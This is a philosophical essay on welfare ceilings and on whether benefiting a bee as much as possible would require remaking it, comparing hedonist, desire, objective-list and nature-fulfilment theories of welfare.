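# Welfare Ceilings and What It Would Take to Benefit a Simple Being as Much as Possible

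## What a welfare ceiling is, and the argument for remaking a simple being

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A being's welfare ceiling is the highest welfare it can have with its current mental capacities. Philosophers use the idea when they compare the lives of people and animals, and when they ask whether people should want far greater mental powers. It also raises a puzzle about how much anyone could help a simple being. Suppose a benefactor with unlimited means tries to do as much good as possible for a bee. The bee may soon have everything that could make its life better, so that the benefactor can do nothing more. Or the benefactor may always be able to do more by giving the bee new capacities or wants, until very little about the bee remains the same.

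Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a philosophical book about life after technology has solved every practical problem, contains a comic story on this theme called "The Exaltation of ThermoRex". A misanthropic billionaire leaves his fortune to his room heater, and the heater becomes self-aware. The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) compares the tale to Voltaire. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives more of the plot. The billionaire, the richest man in the world, thought his cheap heater had improved his life, while the people around him were backbiting and ungracious. His money goes to a foundation for the heater's benefit, and the trustees must decide how to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on an object that has no preferences. They add an AI to it, and the heater gradually becomes superintelligent, perhaps even divine. Arena Magazine's *The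 Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* mentions that it also learns to speak and becomes an international celebrity along the way. At the end, a character asks what the trustees should have done if the heater, soon after getting its AI, had refused to go any further and asked them to disconnect it so that it could remain a heater.

Before any question about ceilings arises, the trustees face the problem that a heater is not a welfare subject. In Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*, Jason Schukraft calls something a welfare subject if and only if things can be good or bad for it in themselves, apart from what they lead to. A new thermostat is good for whoever wants a warm room, but it does nothing for the heater. The heater has no level of welfare for the trustees to raise, not even the zero that a life might have when its goods and bads cancel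 out. When the trustees add the AI, they create someone who can benefit, and whatever good they do afterwards is for that mind. Even if the mind and the heater are the same individual, the heater had no interests that called for the change.

A bee is a different case, if it feels anything at all. It already has some welfare, however slight, and a benefactor can do more or less for it without remaking it. It is a simple beneficiary, meaning a being with few kinds of experience, few wants and little or no conception of itself.

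### What the bee's welfare might consist in

Philosophers give four main kinds of answer. Hedonists take welfare to be the balance of pleasure over pain, so on their view how well a bee's life goes depends only on how it feels to the bee. Desire theorists take welfare to be the satisfaction of a being's wants. Some of them count only the wants it would have if it were fully informed, which are harder to work out for a bee than for a person.

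Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better whatever its subject feels or thinks about them. Their lists often include pleasure too, so a creature that can't have friendship or wisdom can still do well in one respect. Nature-fulfilment theorists hold that a being does well by living the life of its kind. The philosopher Richard Kraut, quoted by Rethink Priorities, thinks unimpeded flight is good for birds. He also thinks that stimulating the pleasure centres of an animal's brain could be very bad for it if this kept it from living the healthy life of its species.

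These accounts disagree about the best life a bee could have. For a hedonist, the ceiling is the most pleasure that a bee's nervous system can produce and sustain. On a nature-fulfilment theory, a bee that forages in good health for a full season might already reach its ceiling.

### Capacity for welfare

Rethink Priorities defines a subject's capacity for welfare as the range between its maximum positive welfare and its minimum negative welfare. The welfare ceiling is the top of that range. The range need not be symmetrical, and a being's worst possible welfare might be much further from neutral than its best. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give an evolutionary reason to expect a similar asymmetry in humans. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating affects those chances as much per second. Natural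 selection may therefore have favored a capacity for extreme pain more than one for extreme pleasure.

The definition depends on what "can" means. If it covers everything that is metaphysically possible, the life of a sow confined to a gestation crate on a factory farm can go very well, because a god might free her and give her the reasoning powers of a superintelligent machine. If it covers only what is possible for a sow who will spend her whole life in the crate, her life can only go badly. Rethink Priorities rejects the first reading because it is useless as a guide to treating real pigs, and the second because it ignores that her life could go much better, which is what makes her confinement a tragedy.

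The proposed remedy is to restrict which possible worlds count. Let w(S, x) be the welfare of subject S in possible world x, and let N be a set of some, but not all, physically possible worlds. The capacity of S is the range from the lowest to the highest value of w(S, x) across the worlds in N, and the ceiling is the highest value. If N contains only the actual world, capacity is just the animal's actual welfare. If N is too large, it includes worlds where someone has rebuilt the animal. Schukraft imagines a pig whose engineered brain gives it pleasures orders of magnitude greater than any creature has yet felt, and excludes such worlds from N. N should capture "all and only the normal variation" in the welfare of species-typical animals.

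Schukraft openly leaves "normal variation" and "species-typical" undefined, and both are hard to define well. Suppose "normal" means statistically common. Few animals meet puzzles and games except in human care, so a zoo that introduces them might appear to raise a species' ceiling by changing the statistics, when it has only helped some animals get nearer to a ceiling they already had. Honey bees present a related problem. A summer worker lives for some weeks and a queen can live for years, yet the same fertilised egg can grow into either, depending on how the colony feeds the larva. Both lives are normal for the species, but knowing how common each one is doesn't settle whether a particular worker could have had the queen's life, in the sense that matters for the worker's ceiling.

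Rethink Priorities also uses the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's distinction between capacity and potential. A being can exercise a capacity now, but it can exercise a potential only after developing a capacity it does not yet have. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piano piece, but few have the capacity. Schukraft treats this as much the same point as the exclusion of the engineered pig, but the two tests can give different results. Learning the piano is well within the normal variation of human lives, so the pleasures of playing fall within N, but by Vallentyne's test they are beyond the present capacity of anyone who has not practised. It is also unclear whether teaching a child to read raises the child's ceiling or only makes the child more likely to get near it.

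The restriction's practical purpose matters more for the puzzle than its vagueness does. Schukraft wants to know how to divide limited resources among the animals that exist. Similarly, *New Open Access Book*, Fischer's announcement of the volume that grew out of the organisation's later research, explains a "moral weight" as an adjustment that makes the estimated impact of projects for animals comparable. For that purpose, a pig rebuilt for bliss is a distraction, at least in the medium term. But a benefactor with unlimited means could bring about the worlds that Schukraft sets aside as remote. Although the definition marks where a pig's ceiling is, it gives no reason to think that the ceiling cannot move or that moving it would not benefit the pig.

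A being reaches saturation when a benefactor can do nothing more for it without changing its capacities or its wants. The definition excludes changes to wants because some wants are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom, for example, imagine a digital mind with a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. If a benefactor could install such preferences at will, then on a simple desire theory no being would ever reach saturation.

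Capacity for welfare is easy to confuse with realised welfare and moral status. Realised welfare is how well a life actually goes. An animal with a wide range of possible welfare might spend its days in a narrow band of it, so a high ceiling does not by itself show that much good is within reach. Moral status is how much a being's interests count when someone decides what to do. Peter Singer holds that equal pains count equally whoever feels them, while Shelly Kagan thinks that a unit of welfare is worth more in a being of higher status. Rethink Priorities accommodates both views by multiplying welfare by a number between 0 and 1, which Singer would set the same for every being with moral standing. If a bee's number were 0.1, a gain of 10 units would count as 1 in the decision, though the bee would still have gained 10. On Kagan's view, more sophisticated minds have higher status, so enlarging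 a bee's mind could also make each later unit of its welfare count for more. That might interest an impartial benefactor, but the higher status would add nothing to the bee's own good.

### The ceiling at a moment and over a life

A ceiling can apply to a moment or to a whole life, and Rethink Priorities takes the momentary kind as basic. The organisation later used different terms in *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, which defines the "welfare range" as the gap between the best and worst states an individual can be in at a time, and capacity for welfare as that range multiplied by lifespan. The later formula separates how good a moment can be from how many moments there are, and a benefactor can change either one without the other.

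Suppose a bee's welfare peaks at 1 unit a day and the bee lives 40 days. Its lifetime ceiling is 1 × 40 = 40 units. If its days average 0.6 units, its lifetime welfare is 24, and a benefactor can add up to 16 more with better forage and fewer parasites. Any further benefit requires a higher ceiling. Making the bee's life ten times as long or its daily peak ten times as high would alone raise the ceiling to 400 units, and doing both would raise it to 10 × 400 = 4,000.

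The two routes to 400 differ in how they change the bee. A longer life gives it more days but leaves its desires and its capacity for feeling the same. A higher peak requires a nervous system that can produce and register states no bee has been in. Bostrom (2013), in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, lists healthspan with cognition and emotion among the general capacities that posthumans might have to a superhuman degree. In that sense a longer life is also an enhancement, though it can leave cognition and emotion unchanged.

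The sums depend on the assumptions that welfare adds up over time and that day 400 can be as good as day 1. The second often fails in people because boredom and tolerance weaken repeated pleasures, but not all goods fade this way. Bostrom, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, suggests that a reader might find nothing new in Shakespeare after some decades of study, while a cup of tea on one's 200th birthday may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. A bee's goods, if it has any, seem more like the tea, in that repetition may not make them less valuable.

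If so, a longer life alone can greatly raise the bee's lifetime total. A bee that lived 4,000 days, about eleven years, at its old peak of 1 would also reach a lifetime ceiling of 4,000. An unaltered bee that lived long enough could match any finite total a remade bee could reach. The case for changing the bee's mind is therefore strongest where something limits the length of its life, since a higher peak yields more over the same number of days, or where the benefactor cares how good each day is as well as the total. If the bee could live forever, both lifetime totals would be infinite, and only the daily figures would distinguish the two lives.

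### The remaking argument

The idea that benefiting a being as much as possible turns it into something else appears in pieces across the literature on animals, human enhancement and digital minds. The argument below is a reconstruction and doesn't follow any one philosopher's version.

1. To benefit a being maximally is to give it the highest welfare that anyone could give it.
2. The being's present capacities cap its welfare.
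3. Greater capacities would allow it more.
4. The being would survive acquiring them.
5. The welfare it would then have counts as its gain.

Maximal benefit therefore remakes the being, and goes on remaking it for as long as its capacities can grow.

The word "could" in the first premise is ambiguous in the same way as the sow's "can". Someone who takes it to cover only normal variation within the species will stop at saturation, and the argument will give them no reason to go further. But the puzzle's benefactor has unlimited means and no obvious reason to read the word so narrowly. The narrow reading is convenient for dividing a charity's budget, but that does not justify it here. A justification might come from the theory of welfare, if what is good for a bee is tied to being a bee, or from morality, if there are things one should not do to a bee even for its own good.

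The second premise is widely shared. Jeff McMahan, in a passage that Rethink Priorities quotes, argues that a being's cognitive and emotional powers determine how well its life can go, so a being with weaker powers has a narrower range. Shulman and Bostrom start with humans, who can live only so long and feel only so much joy. Hunger regulates the pleasure of eating, libido regulates the pleasure of sex, and boredom regulates most other pleasures. Money cannot overcome these limits while human biology stays as it is.

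To support the third premise, Shulman and Bostrom describe "super-beneficiaries", beings superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The term is a politer name for Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Engineered minds might feel bliss that no human brain can produce, have intellectual virtues beyond the human range, and sustain more and deeper friendships for far longer. These examples support the premise under hedonism and objective list theories. Desire theories support it less, because a more sophisticated mind need not have more or stronger desires. Rethink Priorities points out that a honey bee might have a separate strong desire to visit each flower in a meadow, and a praying mantis might want to mate more strongly than any human wants anything. According to its *Theories of Welfare and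 Welfare Range Estimates*, many theories imply that animals' welfare ranges probably differ, but they disagree about how much. Rethink Priorities expects the choice of theory to change its estimates of the gap between humans and other animals by less than a factor of ten, because it thinks pleasure and pain make up a large part of welfare in any case.

The third premise concerns what greater capacities would make possible, so it can be true even if clever animals are often unhappy and understanding can bring new kinds of misery. A dog at the vet may suffer more than its owner would because it does not know that the pain will end, and a person may suffer from dread that no dog could feel. Both are facts about how lives tend to go. New capacities may well lower the floor on welfare as they raise the ceiling, but a benefactor with unlimited means can keep the beneficiary away from the floor.

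How long the remaking would go on depends on whether a mind's capacity for welfare has a maximum. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that pleasure reaches a maximum when a feeling takes up all of a mind's attention and overrides every other concern. They suggest that a larger and "more conscious" mind could plausibly contain more of this maximally intense experience. If they are right, the remaking of the bee would end only at the limits that physics sets on minds.

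The fourth and fifth premises distinguish the bee from the heater. Someone who builds a super-beneficiary from nothing needs neither premise, but also benefits no one who already existed. Shulman and Bostrom see a practical advantage in creating new digital minds rather than altering people, because radical changes to a human psyche "would risk destroying personal-identity" or other things that people value in their nature. Bostrom's essay on becoming posthuman defends two claims. The first, that some posthuman ways of being would be very good, is close to the third premise. The second, that it could be very good for us to become posthuman, also needs something like the fourth and fifth.

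The essay considers doubts about the second claim based on personal identity, commitments to particular people and projects, and ways of life. *Will becoming posthuman be like becoming a new species?* (Shores, 2009) quotes the passage in which Bostrom illustrates the last of these. He describes a view on which a clover would gain nothing by turning into a rhododendron, and a fly would gain nothing by coming to look and behave like a raven. This is an objection to the fifth premise based on the nature-fulfilment theory. On this theory, even if the fly survived the change and had a raven's splendid life, that life would be no improvement for a fly.

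The two premises may also conflict. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* says that the usual reason for thinking people could become posthuman, by uploading their minds for example, is that a person's identity consists only in certain psychological or physical patterns. The usual reason for wanting to become posthuman assumes that one's own survival matters. The paper follows Derek Parfit in holding that survival matters only on a more intuitive view of identity, which the pattern theory rejects. Similarly, a theory loose enough to let the bee survive losing nearly everything beelike about it may make its survival matter too little for the later welfare to count as its gain. A defender of the remaking argument needs an account of identity that supports both premises.

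None of the five premises mentions what the being wants. If ThermoRex had asked the trustees to disconnect the AI, the argument would have given them no reason to comply, unless ignoring the request affected ThermoRex's welfare. On a desire theory it would, because carrying on would frustrate a desire. But the trustees could then change that desire, and ThermoRex might end up glad that they had. The bee cannot refuse, so its benefactor has to decide without that guidance.

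## Whether interests run out, on each theory of welfare

Whether a bee can reach a point where nothing more would benefit it depends on what its welfare consists in. On some theories, a single good season could satisfy every interest the bee has. On others, its welfare is limited at each moment but not over a lifetime. On at least one theory, its welfare has no limit at all if a benefactor may give it new wants.

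### Pleasure, and a very long life as an oyster

On hedonism, the bee's nervous system fixes its daily peak, H, but its total welfare can still exceed that of any finite life, however rich, if the bee lives long enough. *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp 2003) discusses a case against this result that Roger Crisp first published in 1997. An angel offers a soul waiting in heaven a choice between two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, influence the growth of the symphony, and be successful, cheerful and popular until he dies at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which consists entirely of mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

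Suppose an average year of Haydn's 77-year life contains a thousand times as much pleasure as a year of the oyster's. After 77,000 years, the oyster would have had as much pleasure as Haydn, and after one more year it would have had more. A different ratio would change the number of years, but some number would always be enough. Anyone who would still choose Haydn's life, however long an oyster life the angel offered, seems to reject either hedonism or the view that pleasures simply add up.

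John Stuart Mill answered this kind of objection by arguing that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He counts one pleasure as higher than another if people who know both well would not give it up for any amount of the other. Crisp describes the dilemma that critics think Mill faces. If higher pleasures are higher because they are more pleasant, then the difference in quality is only a difference in quantity. If they are higher for some other reason, such as being noble, then something besides pleasure makes a life go well, and hedonism is false.

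Crisp argues that a hedonist can rank Haydn's pleasures above any amount of the oyster's, because quality matters even in the simplest bodily pleasures. Someone who prefers a small glass of cold lemonade to tepid water on a hot day does so because it is cool and sweet. The same person may have just finished *Pride and Prejudice* and think that no amount of lemonade could replace her enjoyment of its wit, syntax and characters. Those features explain why she enjoys the book so much, but on Crisp's view only the enjoyment makes her life better.

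If Crisp is right, more years of drinking nectar would keep adding to the bee's welfare, but they would never be worth as much as pleasures that require a better mind than a bee's. This would support the remaking argument much better than hedonism with a single scale of pleasure does, because the benefactor could no longer match those pleasures just by extending the bee's life.

The ranking has implications that are hard to accept, though. Imagine a long series of pleasures, from reading Austen down to drinking lemonade, each only slightly less fine than the one before it. If extra time could always make up for one step down, enough extra time could make up for all the steps together. So anyone who thinks that no amount of lemonade can replace the novel must also think that, somewhere in the series, no amount of one pleasure can replace another that is only slightly finer. And if even a little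 of a higher pleasure outranks any amount of a lower one, the benefactor should trade 77,000 years of a bee's contentment for one evening on which it understands a Haydn quartet.

It is also hard to say who could judge which pleasures are better for a bee. Mill's test relies on people who know both kinds of pleasure, and a bee that knew both would no longer be a simple being. Crisp's reader judges that no amount of lemonade could replace novels "in the context of her own life", but a bee's life contains no novels. Crisp also suggests that the oyster's life may look so unattractive because the people judging it already strongly prefer lives like Haydn's.

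Crisp has a reason to explain the reaction away because of a further offer he considers from the angel. The angel will alter the soul's desires so that it wants the oyster's pleasures very strongly, both when it chooses and throughout its life as an oyster. Crisp accepts that a hedonist must now call the oyster's life better for the soul. On his account of pleasure, an enjoyable experience is one its subject wants because of how it feels, and the more strongly the subject wants it, the more it is worth.

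This account makes H easier to raise than it first appears, because the bee would need only a stronger liking for the nectar it already drinks, not new senses or more intelligence. Strengthening that liking changes the bee's wants, so it goes beyond saturation, but the bee might still fly the same routes to the same flowers. A hedonist who thinks of pleasure this way can accept that the bee's ceiling moves without accepting that little of the bee would survive the change.

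More complex minds may also raise H by combining emotional and physical pleasures. Rethink Priorities argues that emotional and physical intimacy together make a greater pleasure possible than physical intimacy alone, and that torture which is both emotional and physical can be worse than physical torture. It also mentions that animals that learn slowly may need more intense pain to teach them what to avoid, so humans might on average feel the least intense pain of all. Like the dog's suffering at the vet, though, this concerns how lives tend to go, and Rethink Priorities still thinks that a more complex mind has a wider range.

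### Three ways of counting satisfied wants

Chris Heathwood (2014) writes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most desire theorists think stronger desires count for more. The subject does not have to feel satisfied, because all that matters is whether what it wants comes about.

To say how well a being is doing overall, a desire theorist also has to say how separate satisfactions combine. In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Luca Hemmerich (2023) argues that every desire theory needs a principle for this, and identifies four that desire theorists could adopt. For a benefactor, it matters most whether welfare depends on the number of wants satisfied, the proportion satisfied, or only how few are frustrated. Suppose a bee has three equally strong wants, all of them satisfied. The benefactor then implants seven more of the same strength and satisfies those too.

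| The bee's wants | Sum satisfied | Proportion satisfied | Number frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, all satisfied | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten, all satisfied | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten, nine satisfied | 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Three, two satisfied | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| None | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The implants raise the sum from 3 to 10 and leave the other two scores unchanged. If one of the new wants then goes unsatisfied, the bee is worse off than at the start by both proportion and frustration. It is still much better off by the sum, even if frustrated wants are subtracted, which gives 9 − 1 = 8. Only someone who goes by the sum has a reason to add wants to a bee that already has everything it wants.

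If one of the bee's three wants is instead unsatisfied at the start, adding seven satisfied wants would raise its proportion of satisfied wants from 0.67 to 0.9 without satisfying the original one. Removing the unsatisfied want would raise the proportion to 1. The benefactor can improve the bee's score on this measure in either way, but neither seems as good for the bee as giving it what it wanted.

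If welfare is a sum of desire satisfactions, it has no maximum as long as the benefactor can supply new desires and satisfy them. Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias* whom Heathwood cites as an early example of this view, thinks that to live well is to let one's desires grow as large as possible and satisfy them all. Derek Parfit's well-known objection imagines that he offers to inject someone with an addictive drug. The person will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which Parfit will always supply at once. On the summing view, the person should accept, because a large satisfaction every morning outweighs the occasional wish to be free of the drug. Parfit thinks few people would agree.

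Desires that take no effort to satisfy create the same difficulty without the unpleasant associations of addiction. Hemmerich argues that trivially satisfied desires are a problem for desire theories in general. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the desire is for at least fourteen stars to exist. It would add as much to the bee's sum as an equally strong desire for nectar, and once the bee had it, the benefactor would not have to do anything more to satisfy it.

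Heathwood discusses several ways to exclude the addict's desires, and they have very different results for a bee. One is to count only the desires that a being wants to have. Another, which Parfit preferred, is to count only what someone wants for their life as a whole. Michael Plant (2025) argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that the popular idea of welfare as satisfaction with one's life is really a version of this whole-life desire theory. A bee presumably has no desires about its own desires or about its life as a whole. If either proposal were the whole truth about welfare, the benefactor could not benefit the bee until it had given it the capacity to form such desires. Until then, the bee would be saturated in a strange sense, because its welfare could not rise above zero.

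Heathwood's remaining suggestion, which suits simple beings better, is to count a desire only if its object really appeals to the one who has it. The addict may be driven to take the drug each morning without finding it attractive. A bee's desire for flowers would pass this test if flowers appeal to it in some way, but an implanted desire about the number of stars would probably fail. If there is a limit to how strongly anything can appeal to a bee at one time, the sum would also have a limit at each moment. The desire theory would then give nearly the same advice as Crisp's hedonism, with H as the ceiling for each day and new desires adding to the total for as long as the bee lived.

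If welfare is measured by frustration, the benefactor reaches the ceiling sooner. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Christoph Fehige (1998) argues that, other things being equal, having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as never having had it, a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism. If preferences are all that matters, as Fehige assumes, a life can score zero or less but never more. The bee reaches its ceiling once it has everything it wants, and it would be at the same ceiling if it wanted nothing. Heathwood mentions the Buddhist teaching that well-being comes from extinguishing desire as an objection to the desire theory, but on this version of the theory, extinguishing desire would bring a life to its ceiling.

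Antifrustrationism gives no support to remaking anyone, but it implies that ordinary good lives are worse than they seem. A long, happy life with thousands of satisfied wants and one lasting disappointment scores below zero, and so below the life of a creature that never wanted anything. Many people who find the addict's bargain absurd will find this absurd too. A desire theorist might say instead that satisfying the wants a being already has makes its life positively good, but that this gives no one a reason to create more wants in order to satisfy them. The bee's welfare could then be above zero and still reach a limit.

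None of these measures counts a capacity as good in itself. A bee that gained the ability to hear music would be no better off unless it also came to want to hear music, and it would be worse off if it had that want but lived where there was no music to hear. New capacities add to the sum only through the wants that come with them, and a benefactor could give the bee many new wants without making it any cleverer.

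### Lists of goods, and whether bees and people share one

A bee might have pleasure, but it seems unable to have the other goods on an objective list that Rethink Priorities gives as examples, such as knowledge, friends and meaningful work. Larger animals lack some of these goods too. Octopuses are solitary and probably never have friends, and frogs are unlikely to achieve the kind of wisdom that requires theoretical contemplation.

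On a theory like this, the bee saturates when it has as much as it can get of the few goods within its reach. The full list may never run out, because someone who can have knowledge can always have more of it. New capacities matter more here than on any desire theory, because each one makes another good available, and the bee benefits from having that good whether or not it ever wanted it.

Even so, a single addition might do very little. Guy Fletcher (2009), in *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, imagines two prisoners who have led identical lives of solitude, pain and misery. Shortly before they die, one of them learns from a note left in the cell that gorillas cannot swim. This prisoner did not want to know this and takes no pleasure in it. If knowledge always makes a life better, this prisoner's life went slightly better than the other's, and Fletcher finds this implausible. He concludes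 that the same thing can be good for someone in some circumstances and do nothing for them in others.

If so, giving the bee a better memory and teaching it facts about gorillas might not help it unless it was also curious or had plans in which the facts were useful. The benefactor would then have to rebuild much more of the bee before the first change did any good. On this kind of list theory, changing the bee can raise its ceiling, but a small change might not raise it at all.

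The theory also has to say whether knowledge belongs on a bee's list at all. Eden Lin's *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018) defends the claim that the same theory of welfare is true of every being that has welfare. (Fletcher uses "invariabilism" for a different claim, that whatever makes life better in one context does so in every context.) Lin argues that the number and variety of these beings is no evidence that different theories are true of different ones. He also thinks that invariabilism rules out many existing theories of welfare and makes some of the remaining ones more attractive.

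Rethink Priorities agrees, arguing that the same goods count for every animal, though some animals cannot get all of them. Suppose that flying is good in itself for birds but not for fish. That difference needs an explanation, and saying that flying is good for birds only restates it. If the explanation is that birds have to fly to find food, mate and escape from predators, then flying is good for them only as a means. Birds and fish do seem to share a need to move freely, but even that is probably valuable because it brings them pleasure or gets them what they want.

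That combination supports the remaking argument. If friendship is good for any subject that can have it, then a bee without friends lacks something good, even though it can't feel the lack. Tatjana Višak questions this in reply to Shelly Kagan, who holds a list theory and thinks that people are generally better off than animals because of goods like friendship and achievement. She asks why a solitary animal should be worse off than a social one just because it has no relationships. An invariabilist could answer that it is worse off in that one respect. Alternatively, the list might contain something more general, such as the successful use of whatever capacities a subject has, which a solitary animal could have in full.

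Someone who thinks bees have their own list of goods can deny that the bee is missing anything, but this view runs into difficulty when the benefactor starts to change the bee. Suppose that the benefactor increases the bee's intelligence in a thousand small steps, and that knowledge counts towards its welfare at the end but not at the beginning. Either knowledge suddenly becomes good for the bee at one tiny step, or it becomes good gradually, which is easier to believe. Either way, the benefactor makes knowledge good for the bee by changing what sort of being it is, and before the change the bee had no interest in knowledge for the benefactor to serve. The remaking argument's fifth premise raises the question of whether the new good then counts as a gain for the original bee.

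### Functioning well, from plants to animals

On a nature-fulfilment theory, the ceiling is part of what welfare is. An oak with enough light and water, decent soil and no disease has everything that is good for it as an oak. More water would eventually drown it, and being able to walk would not help it to be an oak.

Plants raise the question of whether everything that can function well has welfare. Christine Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, answers by distinguishing two ways in which something can be good for a thing. One, which she calls functional good, is to help the thing perform its function. A whetstone is good for a knife in this sense because it keeps the knife able to cut. Korsgaard follows Aristotle in taking the function of a living thing to be staying alive and reproducing, so rain and sunshine are good for a plant in much the same way, except that a plant looks after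 itself and a knife does not. Functional good does not require a point of view.

An animal navigates by perceiving the world, and this works only if it finds the things it meets attractive or aversive. It comes to pursue what keeps it in good condition as worth having for its own sake. Korsgaard calls this final good, the kind that might matter morally, and on her account it began with animals. A bee has a final good if flowers and warmth attract it in this way, while a plant has only a functional good, however well it grows.

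She also holds that nothing can be good without being good for some creature. On her view, value is "tethered" to the creatures whose good it is, so a human life cannot be worth more than an animal's without being worth more to someone. This is a problem for a benefactor who wants to turn a bee into something grander simply because the grander life would be better, since that life would have to be better for some creature. Before the change, the only candidate is the bee. Its good lies in functioning well as it is, which doesn't seem to require a philosopher's mind.

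Stimulating the bee's pleasure centres would not help either. Korsgaard thinks of pleasure as the perception of something good, so pleasure is part of a good life only when it is taken in the right things. Once the bee eats when it is hungry, keeps clean, avoids danger and enjoys doing so, the benefactor can add little.

A longer life might be one exception. Most animals have evolved to age, perhaps because a steady supply of new individuals helps a species adapt. Korsgaard denies that a bee is therefore functioning as it should when it dies on time. An animal with a point of view has a self, and its good is the good of that self rather than of its species or genes. Animals do not seek out their own decline or enjoy it when it comes, so in general it is no part of their good. On her view, slowing a bee's ageing could benefit it, though giving it language would not. She leaves open whether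 people would be better off if they never died, since they might run out of aims worth struggling for.

Another exception concerns the self, which in Korsgaard's view comes in degrees. If someone keeps beating a dog, it will often become fearful even if it remembers no particular beating, because its past has changed how it experiences what happens to it now. The more an animal's experiences build on each other like this, the more sense it makes to say that it has a good or bad life and not just good and bad moments. Some things can matter only to animals with a more unified self, and death may matter less to an animal with hardly any self. Korsgaard is less sure that the same is true of pleasure and pain, and says in a footnote that she is ambivalent about the whole conclusion.

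If she is right about the self, however, the welfare ceiling set by functioning well is not the same for every creature. If the moments of a bee's life were more closely connected, things could be better or worse for the bee than they can be now. Her theory gives no reason to make this change for the bee's sake, since the bee can function perfectly well without it. But the theory does not support the idea that a bee and a person have the same amount at stake.

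### Whether a perfect bee's life could equal a perfect human life

Višak (2022) argues in *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, against what she takes to be the dominant view, that welfare subjects of different species have the same capacity for welfare however much their mental abilities differ, so a happy mouse can in principle be as well off as a happy person. Catia Faria's (2024) review, also titled *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, sets out Višak's main arguments and raises some doubts about them.

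One way to make sense of equal capacity is to treat welfare as a ratio: how fully an individual realises its nature, divided by how fully an individual of its kind could. Every ceiling is then 1, and new capacities add nothing because they increase both the numerator and the denominator. They may even do temporary harm. If a bee realises 10 out of a possible 10 and the benefactor gives it a mind that could realise 100, its score immediately falls from 1 to 0.1, and years of education may only bring it back to 1.

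Višak thinks that equal capacity fits several theories of welfare, including those based on pleasure, satisfied desires, met needs or self-fulfilment. She thinks it also fits the way scientists assess animal welfare. Scientists often use a list of "five freedoms", which concern freedom from harms and an animal's ability to respond to challenges, and an animal of any species might have all five.

Višak also has an evolutionary argument. Pleasure helps an animal choose what is good for it, and how pleasant something feels depends on the other options available at the time. Mice and humans both need pleasure for this purpose, so she thinks they are likely to have the same capacity for it. This argument seems too weak to support its conclusion, because feelings only have to rank the options to guide a choice, and a narrow range of pleasures could do this as well as a wide one. Faria raises the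 related objection that species differ in their brains, senses and emotional lives, so the intensity of their feelings may differ too. Existing research suggests that greater intelligence raises intensity in some ways and lowers it in others, which fits Višak's view, but greater emotional complexity appears to widen the range, which doesn't fit it.

The obvious objection to equal capacity is that it makes a perfect bee's life as good as a perfect human life. Harry Lloyd's *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities* (2021) gives a reason to think that people have more to gain and lose. Lloyd agrees that if a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, the human's is almost certainly more important to prevent. People can build friendships, acquire systematic knowledge and express themselves in ways that no mouse can, and a toothache makes all of this hard. But if a person and a dog each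 stub a toe and forget the pain at once, he does not think that the human's pain matters more.

A defender of equal capacity could reply that a toothache interferes with everything in a mouse's life, just as it does in a human's. Lloyd's comparison shows that people have more kinds of activity to lose, but this is evidence of more welfare only to someone who already thinks that those activities add more. Crisp makes a similar point while defending hedonism. If achievement is valuable because it realises one's potential, he asks why anyone thinks that Mozart achieved so much more than a mouse who excelled as much by mouse standards. Crisp takes this as a reason to doubt that achievement is good for us in itself. Višak could instead conclude that the mouse and Mozart did equally well.

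Višak has another argument, which Rethink Priorities illustrates with numbers. In the example, a mouse's welfare can reach 10 and a human's 100, and the mouse is at 9 while an unlucky person is at 10. Anyone who gives priority to the worse off should then help the mouse first, although it is doing nearly as well as it could and the person is doing very badly. Višak concludes that something is wrong with any theory that gives mice and people such different maximums. Kagan agrees that the result is unacceptable, but prefers to adjust each individual's welfare for moral status before comparing welfare levels.

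The example shows that people consider how close a being is to its own ceiling when they decide whom to help, but not that this closeness is the being's welfare. Jeff McMahan, for one, distinguishes the two, calling a being's position relative to a standard its fortune. The argument is also irrelevant to a benefactor who wants to do as much good as possible for one mouse and has no views about priority. If the mouse's ceiling is 10, the benefactor can add only 1 unit without changing the mouse and perhaps 90 more by raising the ceiling.

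Korsgaard would object to comparing the bee with the person at all. If all good is good for someone, there may be no answer to the question of which perfect life is better, only to what is good for each creature. The soul in Crisp's story seems to avoid this objection because it has to choose a life for itself, but it is unclear what could be good for it before it becomes an oyster or a composer. A bee about to be remade is in a different situation because it is already a bee.

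Even if all beings have the same capacity for welfare at each moment, a benefactor can still help them by extending their lives. Višak believes that a longer life offers more welfare, so a cat whose days are as good as a human's ends up worse off because it has fewer of them. She thinks this is no cause for concern while no one can extend the natural life expectancy of cats. Faria points to an earlier argument by Peter Vallentyne that if radical enhancement became possible, people might have to enhance the beings with the least capacity for welfare. For a benefactor with unlimited means, it would be possible. On Višak's view, such a benefactor should give the bee as many good days as possible but need not alter the bee's mind to make each day better.

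| Theory | What saturates | Whether new capacities add welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism with one scale of pleasure | Welfare at each moment; the lifetime total keeps growing with length of life | Yes, if they raise the peak, though extra years can add as much |
| Hedonism with higher pleasures that outrank any amount of lower ones | Welfare at each moment; extra years of lower pleasure never match the higher | Yes, and extra years cannot replace them |
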